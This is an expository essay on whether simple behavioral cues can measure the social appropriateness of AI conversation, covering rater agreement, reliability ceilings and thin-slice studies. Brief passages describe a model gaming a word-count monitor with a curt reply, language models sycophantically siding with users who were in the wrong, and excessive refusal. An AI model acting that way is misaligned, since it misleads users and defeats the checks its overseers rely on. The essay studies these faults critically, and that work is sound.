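# Low-level behavioral cues as measures of social appropriateness in AI conversation

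## Cues, judgments and monitors

A low-level behavioral cue is a feature of behavior that a person or a program can measure with little interpretation, such as the number of words in a reply, the length of a pause or how often someone smiles. Psychologists have for decades compared such measurements with people's overall impressions of one another, and some developers now use them to check the conduct of conversational AI. They hope that a few simple measurements can replace human judgments of social appropriateness, meaning how well an act fits what the people involved expect in that situation, role and relationship.

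In *More than Chit-Chat*, a paper on robots and small talk, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) use an invented conversation to show the kind of fault they want to catch. It takes place in a care home where a robot hands out medication. A resident, Alex, says hello and asks how it's going. The robot replies, "How may I help you?" Alex explains that he is just making conversation and asks whether anything interesting has happened in its world. The robot mentions its database of news articles and offers information on a topic of his choice. Alex instead remarks that the weekend will be nice and asks how the robot would spend it. The robot replies with a weather forecast, giving temperatures in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

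None of these replies is rude, but any reader can see that Alex wants company and is getting the kind of answers a help desk gives. What could a program count to detect this?

Length is one possible cue. The robot's three replies are 6, 18 and at least 34 words long, compared with 5, 10 and 16 for Alex. Service vocabulary is another, with "help" in the first reply and "information" in the second. Other obvious cues would be misleading. Two of the robot's replies contain a question to Alex, so a count of questions would make the robot look interested in him. The forecast is full of pleasant words ("ideal", "comfortable"), so a program that adds up the emotional charge of words would probably score it well.

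Real conversations show the same pattern. Ramnauth's team had three volunteers hold 150 casual conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, all of them far behind current models. Two assistants rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which speaker had produced it. On wordiness, the models averaged 4.55 and the humans 1.23. On tone, they averaged 3.02 and 2.99. The models also grew wordier as a conversation went on, while their tone did not change. A program that monitored only tone would have missed nearly all of the difference between the models and the humans.

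In the later paper *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) concede that the overall quality of small talk is hard to measure directly, but argue that many violations show up in lower-level signals, such as replies that get longer and more assistive. The ratings give this some support, but less than the size of the gap suggests. They show that models and people differed in wordiness, but because the assistants did not rate appropriateness, they don't show that wordiness made the replies inappropriate. The volunteers' own comments are more direct evidence: in *A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) counted excessive advice or detail in 102 of the 150 conversations.

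### Cues and global judgments

"Warm", "awkward" and "appropriate" are global judgments, overall ratings that need interpretation and that psychologists call molar. In speech, the silence before an answer and the number of words per minute are cues, while "nervous" is a judgment. In video, an observer can count nods or time how long a doctor looks at a patient, and can separately judge whether the doctor is friendly. In text, word count and the number of named entities (people, places, organizations) are cues, and "condescending" is a judgment. Some measures fall in between. Rating wordiness from 1 to 5 takes more interpretation than counting words, but much less than judging whether the reply was appropriate.

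In *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of research on short excerpts of behavior, Murphy and Hall (2021) note that software can extract pauses, turn-taking and nodding automatically. They say software may be unable to code qualities such as friendliness, anxiety and competence, because an observer has to integrate many cues to judge them. They also warn against assuming that an exact measurement is psychologically meaningful. A language model can now rate friendliness on request, but its rating is a global judgment and has to be validated in the same way as a human rater's.

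People can judge the same cue in opposite ways. When Ramnauth's team put their small-talk system on a tabletop robot, some participants remarked on the delay before it spoke. All five who mentioned the delay with the ordinary language model disliked it, using words such as "awkward" and "slow", while all six who mentioned it with the modified system liked it, calling it "human-like" or "thoughtful". These are very few people, and their comments were unprompted, but measuring the length of the delays would not have shown which ones people liked.

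### What a monitor does with a cue

A monitor is a program that scores an AI's conversational turns, during the conversation or afterwards. It computes one or more cues from a turn, converts them into a score, and flags the turn if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The developer decides what a flag does, such as adding an entry to a log for a person to read or blocking the reply. In the Grounded Observer, which Ramnauth and her colleagues built, a flag can send the reply back for rewriting.

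Suppose a monitor flags any turn of more than 15 words. In the care home, it catches the robot's offer of news and its forecast but misses "How may I help you?", which is too short. It would also flag Alex's remark about the weekend, which is good small talk but 16 words long. Raising the limit to 20 words clears Alex but also lets the offer of news through. Adding a second rule that flags "help" and "information" catches all three of the robot's replies and none of Alex's. This perfect record is very weak evidence that the rules work, because they were written after the six turns had been read. The word rule would also flag "How may I help you?" if Alex had dropped his pills, when the question would be appropriate.

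False alarms of this sort can be caught, because someone can review the flagged turn and disagree. Misses are harder to notice, because a turn that the monitor failed to interpret looks the same in the log as one that was fine. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement of their system's rules "may fail silently" if the system cannot detect a user's mood or the social context.

### Correlation and agreement

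To find out whether a cue tracks a judgment, a researcher collects both for the same set of replies. The judgment is the criterion the cue has to predict. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when high values of one variable go with high values of the other, negative when high values go with low ones, and zero when there is no straight-line relation. For example, if people rate replies of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 words at 4, 5, 2, 4 and 1 for appropriateness, *r* is about −0.67, because the longer replies tend to get lower ratings.

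A two-word answer can be as off-putting as an eighty-word one. If medium-length replies are best, the linear correlation between length and appropriateness could be close to zero even though length matters a good deal.

The ratings need checking too, because people disagree. Simple percentage agreement makes ratings look more reliable than they are, because it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each label 90 percent of replies appropriate at random will agree about 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

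Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Two of them agree on 17 traces, or 85 percent. One calls 30 percent of the traces abnormal and the other 45 percent, so they would agree on about 52 percent by chance (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Their kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. The full panel has five members, one of whom calls 60 percent of the traces abnormal. The panel's kappa is 0.45 with that member and 0.75 without. A low kappa can therefore mean that everyone is a little unsure, or that one person applies a different standard.

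Kappa also drops when nearly all the cases are alike, as they normally are in a log of mostly acceptable conversation. Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and each objects to eight, but only one reply draws an objection from both. They agree on 86 replies, yet kappa is about 0.05. Of the 15 replies that at least one rater objected to, which are the kind a monitor is meant to find, they agree on only one.

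For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017), a study of psychological tests, defines it as the variance (a measure of spread) from real differences between the people measured, divided by that variance plus the variance from error and from shifts between sessions. The same calculation applies to ratings of replies, with replies in place of people and raters in place of sessions. If real differences between replies contribute a variance of 3 and everything else contributes 1, the coefficient is 3/4, or 0.75. If the same raters score a set of more similar replies, with a real variance of 1, it falls to 0.50 even though the raters are just as careful.

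Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for either measure. If one rater scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the raters disagree on every reply.

In the small-talk study, raters agreed reasonably well on a subset of 20 conversations, with a kappa of 0.81 for wordiness, 0.78 for tone, 0.74 for specificity and 0.65 for coherence. Agreement was lowest for coherence, perhaps because raters have to judge a reply against what came before it. Appropriateness requires more interpretation than any of these four, so agreement on it could well be lower still.

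### The ceiling that unreliable ratings set

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result across raters, excerpts or occasions, and it limits how well any cue can appear to perform. Think of each rating as a true value plus an error. If the errors have nothing to do with the cue, they widen the spread of the ratings without adding anything to the part that moves with the cue. Correlation is the shared movement divided by the spreads, so it shrinks. Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

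observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the cue × reliability of the ratings)

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the reliability is 0.95 for the cue and 0.60 for the appropriateness ratings. (A word count on a fixed text never changes, but speech recognition makes mistakes, and another sample of the same robot's talk would give a somewhat different count.) The ceiling is then √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.60 is therefore much stronger than it looks, because even a cue with a true correlation of 1 would reach only about 0.75.

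Averaging ratings from more raters raises the ceiling, while collecting more replies does not, because the raters' errors partly cancel. If a single rater's reliability is 0.60, the average of four such raters has a reliability of about 0.86, and the ceiling rises to 0.90.

The formula can be run backwards to estimate the correlation that perfect ratings would have given, but the result depends heavily on the reliability used. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, starts from an observed correlation of 0.70 between ratings of still and moving images. Correcting it with one published estimate of reliability gives 0.96, while using another gives 0.83. Small samples add further error. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected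 values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The ceiling also holds only if the errors are unrelated to the cue. Tired raters might mark down long replies without reading them to the end. Their errors would then depend on length, and word count would predict their ratings very well. A correlation above the calculated ceiling can result from chance in a small sample or from this kind of shortcut.

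### Three separate questions

Researchers test predictive validity, or whether cues predict judgments, by correlating cues with ratings. This requires cues and ratings for the same behavior, raters who agree reasonably well, and replies that were not used to choose the cues. Much of the evidence comes from studies of people, often from excerpts of under five minutes, which psychologists call thin slices. Researchers need separate evidence to know whether the findings apply to machines.

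A score can correlate well with ratings without measuring appropriateness, as the tired raters show. Even when the ratings are careful, a cue can predict them for a reason that holds only in one set of data. In the small-talk conversations, the models were both wordy and eager to assist, so word count could have been a proxy for unwanted advice. Among residents who enjoy long stories, the same count might predict nothing, or predict the reverse. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended concept.

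Everything so far concerns replies that a model produced without regard to the score, and the link may not survive optimization. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about. Once a developer trains a model on the score, or discards replies until one passes, it becomes a target, and there may be ways to raise it without improving the conduct. Such a result counts as gaming even if nobody intended it. For example, when asked how it would spend the weekend, the care-home robot could answer, "Sunny. 75 degrees. Bring a hat." This reply passes both rules of the toy monitor because it is six words long and contains neither "help" nor "information", but it still leaves Alex with nobody to chat with.

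## What social appropriateness is and whose judgment defines it

The reply "Sunny. 75 degrees. Bring a hat." would suit a hiker who had asked about the weather, but not Alex, who was trying to make conversation. The words are the same in both cases, so whether a reply is appropriate depends partly on its context.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe appropriateness as a community's shared sense of which conduct, dress and speech to adopt and which to avoid. People create this sense together by sanctioning behavior, which includes both approval and disapproval. Among strangers, a behavior is a norm when people in general encourage it, or discourage its opposite, out of convention. If everyone stopped treating a behavior as inappropriate, it would no longer be inappropriate, although no individual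 can bring this about alone. Leibo and colleagues call norms arbitrary for this reason, but people can still take them seriously. For example, one group of religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

Norms vary with the situation and with the roles, identities, and culture of the people present. This applies to software too. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same language model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. A joke that would annoy someone in the first app is welcome in the second, because the user accepted different norms by opening a different app.

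Some norms last for generations and others change fast. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a minority with its own convention converted the whole group once it made up about a quarter of it. A monitor with thresholds based on old ratings could therefore enforce a norm that people have since dropped.

People apply most norms without deliberating. Leibo and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a traveler named Martha spends the night with an old college friend. Looking for something to read that evening, she passes over her friend's journals without thinking and chooses short stories, though the journals would interest her more. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge. Martha has to think only when she lacks the norms, for example when she wonders whether a former exchange student in Tokyo would welcome an unexpected call.

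Many norms are also implicit. People agree about particular cases, such as whether someone is standing too close, but can't state the rule. Anyone building a monitor therefore has a reason to ask people to judge actual replies, because written rules will leave out a good deal.

### The five poliTE factors

Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues (2022) studied social appropriateness for artificial assistants in a German project called poliTE. After collecting around 5,000 publications, they concluded in *Theory and Practice of Sociosensitive and Socioactive Systems* that there can be no universal definition, and proposed five factors for designers to consider instead. The last column of the table below applies these factors to Alex and the robot.

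| Factor | What it covers | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | What someone is doing, when and to what end | Alex is greeting the robot and has no request |
| Situational context | Place, time, formality | A medication round in the building where he lives |
| Individual specifics | Age, health, mood and other personal traits | Whether Alex is lonely or hard of hearing |
| Relations between the parties | Closeness, status, power | The robot serves him and may see him every day |
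| Standards of customary practice | The customs of the group | A remark about the weekend invites a remark in return |

Much of this matches the three kinds of context in Leibo and colleagues' theory. Bellon and colleagues separate a person's own traits from the relationship, which is useful for a machine that may have information about only one. But they offer a checklist, and don't try to explain why customs exist or say how much each factor matters.

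A fixed set of weights would probably fail anyway, because a single fact about relationships can reverse a judgment. In one of their examples, a shopper picks up his groceries and walks out without paying. This looks like theft until an onlooker notices that the cashiers are unconcerned and guesses that the man owns the shop or has a tab there.

Bellon and colleagues also distinguish observables, which a person or a sensor can detect, from indicators, which are observables that someone has interpreted. For example, a thermostat reading of 19 °C indicates a comfortable room, while the same reading on a kettle indicates that the water is far from boiling. Low-level cues are observables, so a count of 34 words does not indicate anything about conduct until someone interprets it in a given setting. *Social appropriateness in HMI*, an article on the same five factors, treats it as unsettled whether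 the same interpretations hold for people and for machines.

### Politeness, kindness, harmlessness and satisfaction

Politeness is an unreliable substitute for appropriateness, though a tempting one because software can estimate it fairly easily. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated systems gave high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens. One post began "So proud of this bitch" and congratulated a friend on a television appearance. It is not polite, but it is entirely appropriate among the people it was meant for. Conversely, the linguist Richard Watts, whose work Bellon and colleagues draw on, classes over-polite behavior as inappropriate, along with rudeness.

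A remark meant kindly can still be out of place. Suppose a man jokes critically about his own father, and a friend, wanting to take his side, agrees that the father is the worst. Many people accept such criticism of a father from his son but not from others.

A response can be harmless but still inappropriate. If an assistant for writing fantasy games refuses to describe a sword fight, the refusal hurts nobody, but it is inappropriate in an app made for such scenes. Leibo and colleagues treat excessive refusal as just as serious a problem as offensive output. They also point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, so even a perfect monitor of appropriateness would not reliably detect unethical behavior.

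User satisfaction is the hardest of the four to separate. Suppose a companion chatbot adapts to its one user, who sends it extremist jokes and enjoys getting similar ones back. Leibo and colleagues worry that such a chatbot would teach him that others accept these views, and suggest that it should express mild disapproval. Yet they also hold that appropriateness matters only in groups and that private conduct concerns society less. If nobody else ever sees the conversation, it isn't obvious whose norm the chatbot has broken. The case for objecting depends on what the user may later do among other people.

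### Minimal pairs

Linguists test what a feature contributes by comparing two items that differ only in that feature. The same method can show which aspects of social appropriateness behavioral cues don't capture.

Suppose a user writes that her father died on Monday and that she keeps reaching for the phone to call him. One reply is "I'm so sorry. Would you like to tell me about him?" Another is "I'm so sorry. Would you like to hear me imitate him?" Nearly everyone would accept the first and recoil from the second, though both have eleven words, one apology and one question. The words that differ carry no obvious emotional charge, so a program that adds up the sentiment of individual words should score the two replies about equally.

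In a second kind of pair, the reply stays the same and the context changes. For example, the robot says "How may I help you?" both when Alex says hello and when he drops his pills. *Context Matters* (Mohamed, Lemaignan and colleagues) gives the nonverbal example of a joyful expression, which is appropriate at a celebration but inappropriate at a funeral.

If two replies have the same value for every cue a monitor computes, but only one reply is appropriate, any rule using only those values will give both the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. More training data or a better formula won't fix this while the input stays the same.

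The proof applies only to the cues on the list. A developer could separate the two condolences by adding a rule about the word "imitate", but would then have to deal with the next pair that the cues can't separate. No cue computed from the reply alone can separate two identical replies. That requires information about the context, some of which may be missing from the conversation. As Leibo and colleagues note, a chatbot typically has no information about who its user is, why they are talking to it or whether anyone else is listening.

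Minimal pairs do not show that cues are useless. Suppose a log of 1,000 replies contains 50 such pairs. The monitor must get one reply in each pair wrong, but it could still reach 95 percent accuracy by judging all the others correctly. Finding out how often such pairs occur requires data from real conversations, not more invented examples. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. When a monitor accepts both condolences, its one error is approving an offer to impersonate a dead man.

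### Who gets to decide

"Nearly everyone would recoil" is a claim about people's judgments, which differ. In the care home, Alex could rate the robot's replies himself, or a resident at the next table, a nurse with training in communication, or a panel of people who share Alex's background could rate them. A cue that predicts one of these judgments may not predict another.

Sometimes the company using the raters decides what counts as appropriate. Leibo and colleagues observe that companies can use raters as juries rather than voters. A juror applies the rules she is given, even if she disagrees with them, and a rater with a detailed rubric does the same with the company's rules. If such raters agree closely, the rubric is clear, but users and bystanders may still have a different idea of good conduct.

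Bystanders can agree fairly well when the faults are obvious. Mohamed and colleagues put a robot in a university library and programmed it to be unhelpful. When visitors asked about books, it told them the books were on the shelves. Two labelers marked the stretches where the robot's answers were socially inappropriate or showed that it had misunderstood the visitor's speech. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.70, although they may have found the misunderstandings easier to spot than the social faults.

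### Experts, crowds and language models

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared different judges of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questionnaire, for a total of 21 questions. Three experts, three language models and a varying number of crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) answered the questions.

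Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The method slightly favors the model because they compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other individually.

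The medians also hide large differences between questions. The expert column below gives the middle value of the three expert pairs.

| What the judges rated | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
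| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Experts agreed most when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether the supporter had shown understanding, which takes more inference. The model did very well at judging the features experts could point to, but it was poor at recognizing dismissiveness, a fault that a monitor should catch.

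Only the relevance question, out of the 21, mentions appropriateness. It asks whether the responses seemed "appropriate to the conversation" and on-topic. On this question, the crowd came closest to the experts and the model did badly. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one question about 50 conversations and kappa is unstable when most replies are acceptable. Still, it is a reason not to assume a model that judges empathy well will judge appropriateness equally well.

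Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They also interpreted some replies differently. One supporter replied to a person in difficulty with a remark that began "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treated her trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought the remark validated her emotions, one thought it encouraged her to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions.

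The results so far favor the experts, but in one of the collections, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of its nine questions, the crowd agreed with these recipients better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Most of the questions ask how a reply would make the person feel, and the recipient's own report is surely the natural criterion for that. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the recipients agreed because both inflated their ratings to be nice. Even if so, the experts' agreement with each other did not make them good at predicting the recipients' ratings.

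Lay people may be better at ranking replies than at scoring them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that participants reliably recognized replies that met the accepted criteria for empathic communication as expressing more empathy. Scoring every reply too generously by the same amount lowers kappa but leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged.

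### When people prefer flattery

A more serious objection to lay ratings is that people may like replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) studies "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user, as when someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies, "You did what's right for you."

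The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They first tested 11 language models, now superseded, on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

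In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. In all three experiments, people who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about one to two points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point to one and a half points. They still rated the quality of the replies 9 to 15 percent higher.

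Each participant saw either flattering or frank replies, never both, so this preference is a difference between group averages. The study had no neutral condition, and all the participants lived in the United States. But the result held for both invented and real conflicts, and it is a problem for developers who train models on users' approval.

One of the experiments also comes close to testing a minimal pair, because it varied the reply's tone (warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like) separately from whether the reply endorsed the user. Endorsement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either, so a monitor that measured warmth would have missed the effect of endorsement.

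The experiments are a strong argument against using the user's satisfaction as the criterion, but a much weaker one against lay judgment in general, so they don't establish that experts should decide. The standard that the sycophantic replies violated came from lay people, the strangers on Reddit who had read the same disputes and ruled against the poster. Those strangers were judging someone else's behavior, while the participants were hearing about their own, or imagining that they were.

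### Choosing a criterion

The best argument for lay judgment follows from the theory of Leibo and colleagues. If a norm exists because people hold it, an expert who disagrees with the whole community about what is appropriate there is mistaken, unlike a doctor, who can be right about a disease when all her patients are wrong.

There is also a fairness argument for relying on lay people's judgments. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, point out that a small number of researchers and developers make decisions about systems meant for everyone else. In their survey of 200 US adults, participants judged the social intelligence of AI agents mainly by observable behavior and didn't need to believe that the agents had intentions of their own. Lay judgments therefore have a concrete basis, though the survey didn't test whether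 they are sound.

Experts know more about consequences, including harms that a user won't notice or will even enjoy. They were also fairly consistent in Kumar and colleagues' study, which matters because unreliable ratings limit how well any cue can appear to perform. But consistency can come from shared training, and training in communication does not make someone an expert on every community. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that both human moderators and automated systems flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. A member of the community would be a better judge of those posts.

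The most defensible criterion for appropriateness, then, is the judgment of several people who belong to the relevant community and have no stake in the conversation. Experts can better judge whether a reply is likely to do harm, and only the user can say whether she liked it. Researchers should collect these judgments separately, because the same cue can correlate positively with one and negatively with another. In the Reddit disputes, a count of phrases like "you did the right thing" would probably correlate positively with users' ratings of quality and negatively with the strangers' judgments. Averaging the two could bring the correlation close to zero, so the cue would look irrelevant even though it predicts both.

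## What short excerpts of behavior predict

Asking several people to judge every conversation is slow and expensive, so it helps to know how much of a conversation they need to see. Psychologists have found that strangers can form useful impressions from a few seconds of behavior. Even a clip that short contains far more information than a count of behavioral cues, so this finding doesn't show that a few simple measurements would be enough.

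### The 1992 meta-analysis

*Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) introduced the term "thin slice" and combined the results of 44 earlier studies. In each study, untrained people rated at most five minutes of someone's behavior, and researchers compared the ratings with other information about that person. For example, they compared ratings of therapists' voices with what the therapists' supervisors thought of them, and ratings of speakers' honesty with whether the speakers had lied.

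Some of the studies used the same people, so Ambady and Rosenthal merged them into 38 independent results. All 38 were positive, and the average correlation was 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.48. Rosenthal or his former students had produced 21 of the results, but the 17 from other laboratories also averaged 0.39.

The length of the excerpt seemed to make no difference. The average correlation was 0.33 for excerpts under 30 seconds and 0.45 for those of four to five minutes, but it did not rise steadily in between. The channel also made no reliable difference. The average correlation was 0.26 for tone of voice, 0.29 for written transcripts, 0.40 for the face, and 0.54 for the face and body together.

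These comparisons include too few results to show that length and channel are irrelevant. Only four results came from excerpts of four to five minutes, and one from excerpts of two to three minutes. The gap between transcripts and the face and body is large, but not statistically significant. For a chatbot that communicates only in text, 0.29 is probably a better guide than 0.39, though it comes from just six results.

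### What a correlation of 0.39 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.39 gives the share of the variance in the outcomes that the ratings accounted for, which is about 15 percent.

Another way to interpret the figure is to pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher rating also has the better outcome. If both variables follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance of winning is

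1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For *r* = 0.39 this is about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Ambady and Rosenthal give a higher figure, writing that thin slices allow correct classification nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent without them. Their method divides people into two equal groups by rating and two equal groups by outcome, then adds half the correlation to 50 percent and subtracts half from it, which gives 69.5 and 30.5. But the lower figure is the share of low-rated people who have the better outcome. Someone who guesses without seeing an excerpt will be right half the time. The higher figure is correct if each variable has only two values. If both variables are normally distributed and the researcher splits them at the median, the share of correct classifications is again 63 percent.

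Accuracy 13 percentage points above chance can still be useful. Ambady and Rosenthal compared their result with older research that had used interviews, psychological tests and long acquaintance to predict similar outcomes. The median correlation in that research was 0.31, so a few minutes of observation did about as well as methods that take much more time and effort. But an error rate of 37 percent on such pairs would be poor for a monitor that has to judge individual replies.

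### Thirteen teachers with the sound off

The best-known thin-slice experiment is in Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), *Half a Minute*. They took videos of 13 graduate students teaching classes at a private university and cut three ten-second clips from each, taken near the start, in the middle and near the end of the class. Nine undergraduates watched the clips without sound and rated the teachers on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and honesty. Ambady and Rosenthal averaged the nine judges' ratings for each quality, added the 15 averages to get a global score, and compared the results with the ratings that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

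The global score correlated with the students' ratings at 0.76. Correlations for the separate qualities ranged from 0.84 for "optimistic" to 0.26 for "not anxious", with "honest" at 0.32. These figures are imprecise because there were only 13 teachers. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.92 for the global score and −0.28 to 0.74 for "honest". The teaching center had also chosen teachers with a wide range of student ratings, which tends to raise correlations.

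Averaging the judges' scores also helped. The global score had a reliability of 0.85 for the nine judges together but only 0.36 for a single judge. Spearman's formula implies that one judge's score would have correlated with the students' ratings at about 0.49.

Two other undergraduates counted specific behaviors in the same clips, including smiles, nods, frowns and fidgets. Ambady and Rosenthal then repeated the experiment with 13 high school teachers, using the principal's rating as the outcome. The table lists some of the correlations with each outcome.

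| What observers judged or counted | College teachers | School teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Global score | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Supportive | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Honest | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Fidgeting with the hands | −0.70 | no figure |
| Fidgeting with an object | −0.56 | no figure |
| Frowning | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Nodding | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Smiling | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Touching the head | 0.12 | −0.49 |

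Ambady and Rosenthal conclude that global impressions predicted the outcomes better than specific behaviors did. The table mostly supports this conclusion, but fidgeting with the hands predicted the outcomes almost as well as the global score did. A developer who saw only the college results might reasonably build a system that measures fidgeting.

The fidgeting finding is uncertain. The researchers reported correlations for 12 behaviors, and the strongest of 12 is likely to be overstated. They also gave no figure for fidgeting among the school teachers, so it is unclear from this work whether the finding would hold up. A correlation can change between groups, as it did for head touching, which went with slightly better ratings in the first group and clearly worse ones in the second.

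The single qualities were also unstable. "Confident" fell from 0.82 to 0.35, which is unsurprising with such small groups. Part of the global score's advantage may therefore come from combining many ratings, while each count was tested alone. A fairer comparison would combine the counts into one formula, but 13 teachers are too few for that, because a formula with 12 weights and a constant can match 13 scores perfectly even if the counts are random numbers.

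In the college study, most of the counts predicted the outcome less well than the ratings did, and careless counting does not explain why. The people who counted agreed with each other much more than the people who rated. The average reliability of one observer was 0.70 for the counts and 0.24 for the ratings.

Ambady and Rosenthal explain the weak results for smiling by pointing out that people interpret a smile in context. A smile may be warm, condescending or threatening, depending on what else the person is doing. Among the school teachers, the number of smiles correlated with the judges' global score at 0.71 but with the principal's rating at only 0.33. A cue can therefore be a much better guide to the impression someone makes than to what that impression is supposed to predict. Researchers use the lens model to compare these two links and work out which cues people rely on and which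 they should.

### Three questions about an excerpt

Murphy and Hall distinguish three meanings of the common claim that thin slices "work". Suppose a researcher has one minute of video from a longer conversation in which a woman named Jacinda smiles a lot.

A minute of conversation is representative if people who smile more than others during it also smile more than others in the rest of the conversation. It has predictive validity if the amount of smiling correlates with a different variable, such as how nervous people say they felt. A viewer's judgment is accurate if it matches the correct answer to the same question. For example, a researcher can compare a viewer's rating of how extraverted someone is with that person's score on a personality test. Murphy and Hall treat accuracy as a special case of predictive validity. Ambady and Rosenthal called their 1992 correlations accuracy, but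 Murphy and Hall point out that these correlations are evidence of predictive validity in general, since a rating of a therapist's warmth and a supervisor's opinion of the therapist are about different things.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, a person's rate of nodding might be steady but unrelated to how polite others find her.

*Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions* (Murphy et al., 2015) tested how well short slices represent full interactions, using four sets of recordings. These included students getting acquainted, mock and real job interviews, and medical students talking to an actor who played a patient. Coders, and in some cases software, measured up to six behaviors in slices of 30 seconds or one minute.

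Gaze was the most consistent. Two slices of the same person's gaze correlated at about 0.60, compared with about 0.40 for nods and 0.25 for speaking time. To reach a combined reliability of 0.80, a researcher needs three slices for gaze, six for nods and twelve for speaking time. Schmid Mast and colleagues suspect that speaking time depends heavily on the other person, because someone whose partner talks constantly has little chance to speak.

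They also measured how long an excerpt from the start of the conversation had to be to represent the whole. For five of the behaviors, the first one and a half to two minutes correlated with the total at above 0.70. Speaking time needed three and a half to four minutes, and the total covered only five or six. These correlations are partly automatic because the total includes the excerpt. Even if a person's behavior in the first half of a conversation were unrelated to their behavior in the second, the first half would correlate with the total at about 0.71, provided both halves varied equally.

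The opening of a conversation was often the least representative part, perhaps because greetings follow a script. To learn how a speaker normally behaves, it is better to sample from the middle.

Short excerpts can also fail to predict behavior in the full interaction. Murphy and Hall describe a study by James and colleagues of mothers playing with their deaf children. Three-minute slices did not represent the full 18 minutes, and James's team wrote that they would have reached considerably different conclusions from the slices alone. Short excerpts also tend to miss rare behaviors. If someone crosses her arms twice in an hour, most short excerpts will not include either instance.

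*How Long?* (Murphy, Ruben and colleagues, 2025) used five existing sets of recordings to compare three ways of measuring gaze, gestures, nods and smiles: timing them, counting them and rating how much of each there was. The three measures of each behavior agreed strongly, so a developer can probably use whichever is easiest. This agreement is evidence that the measures capture the same behavior, but not that people who smile more behave better.

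### Do longer excerpts help?

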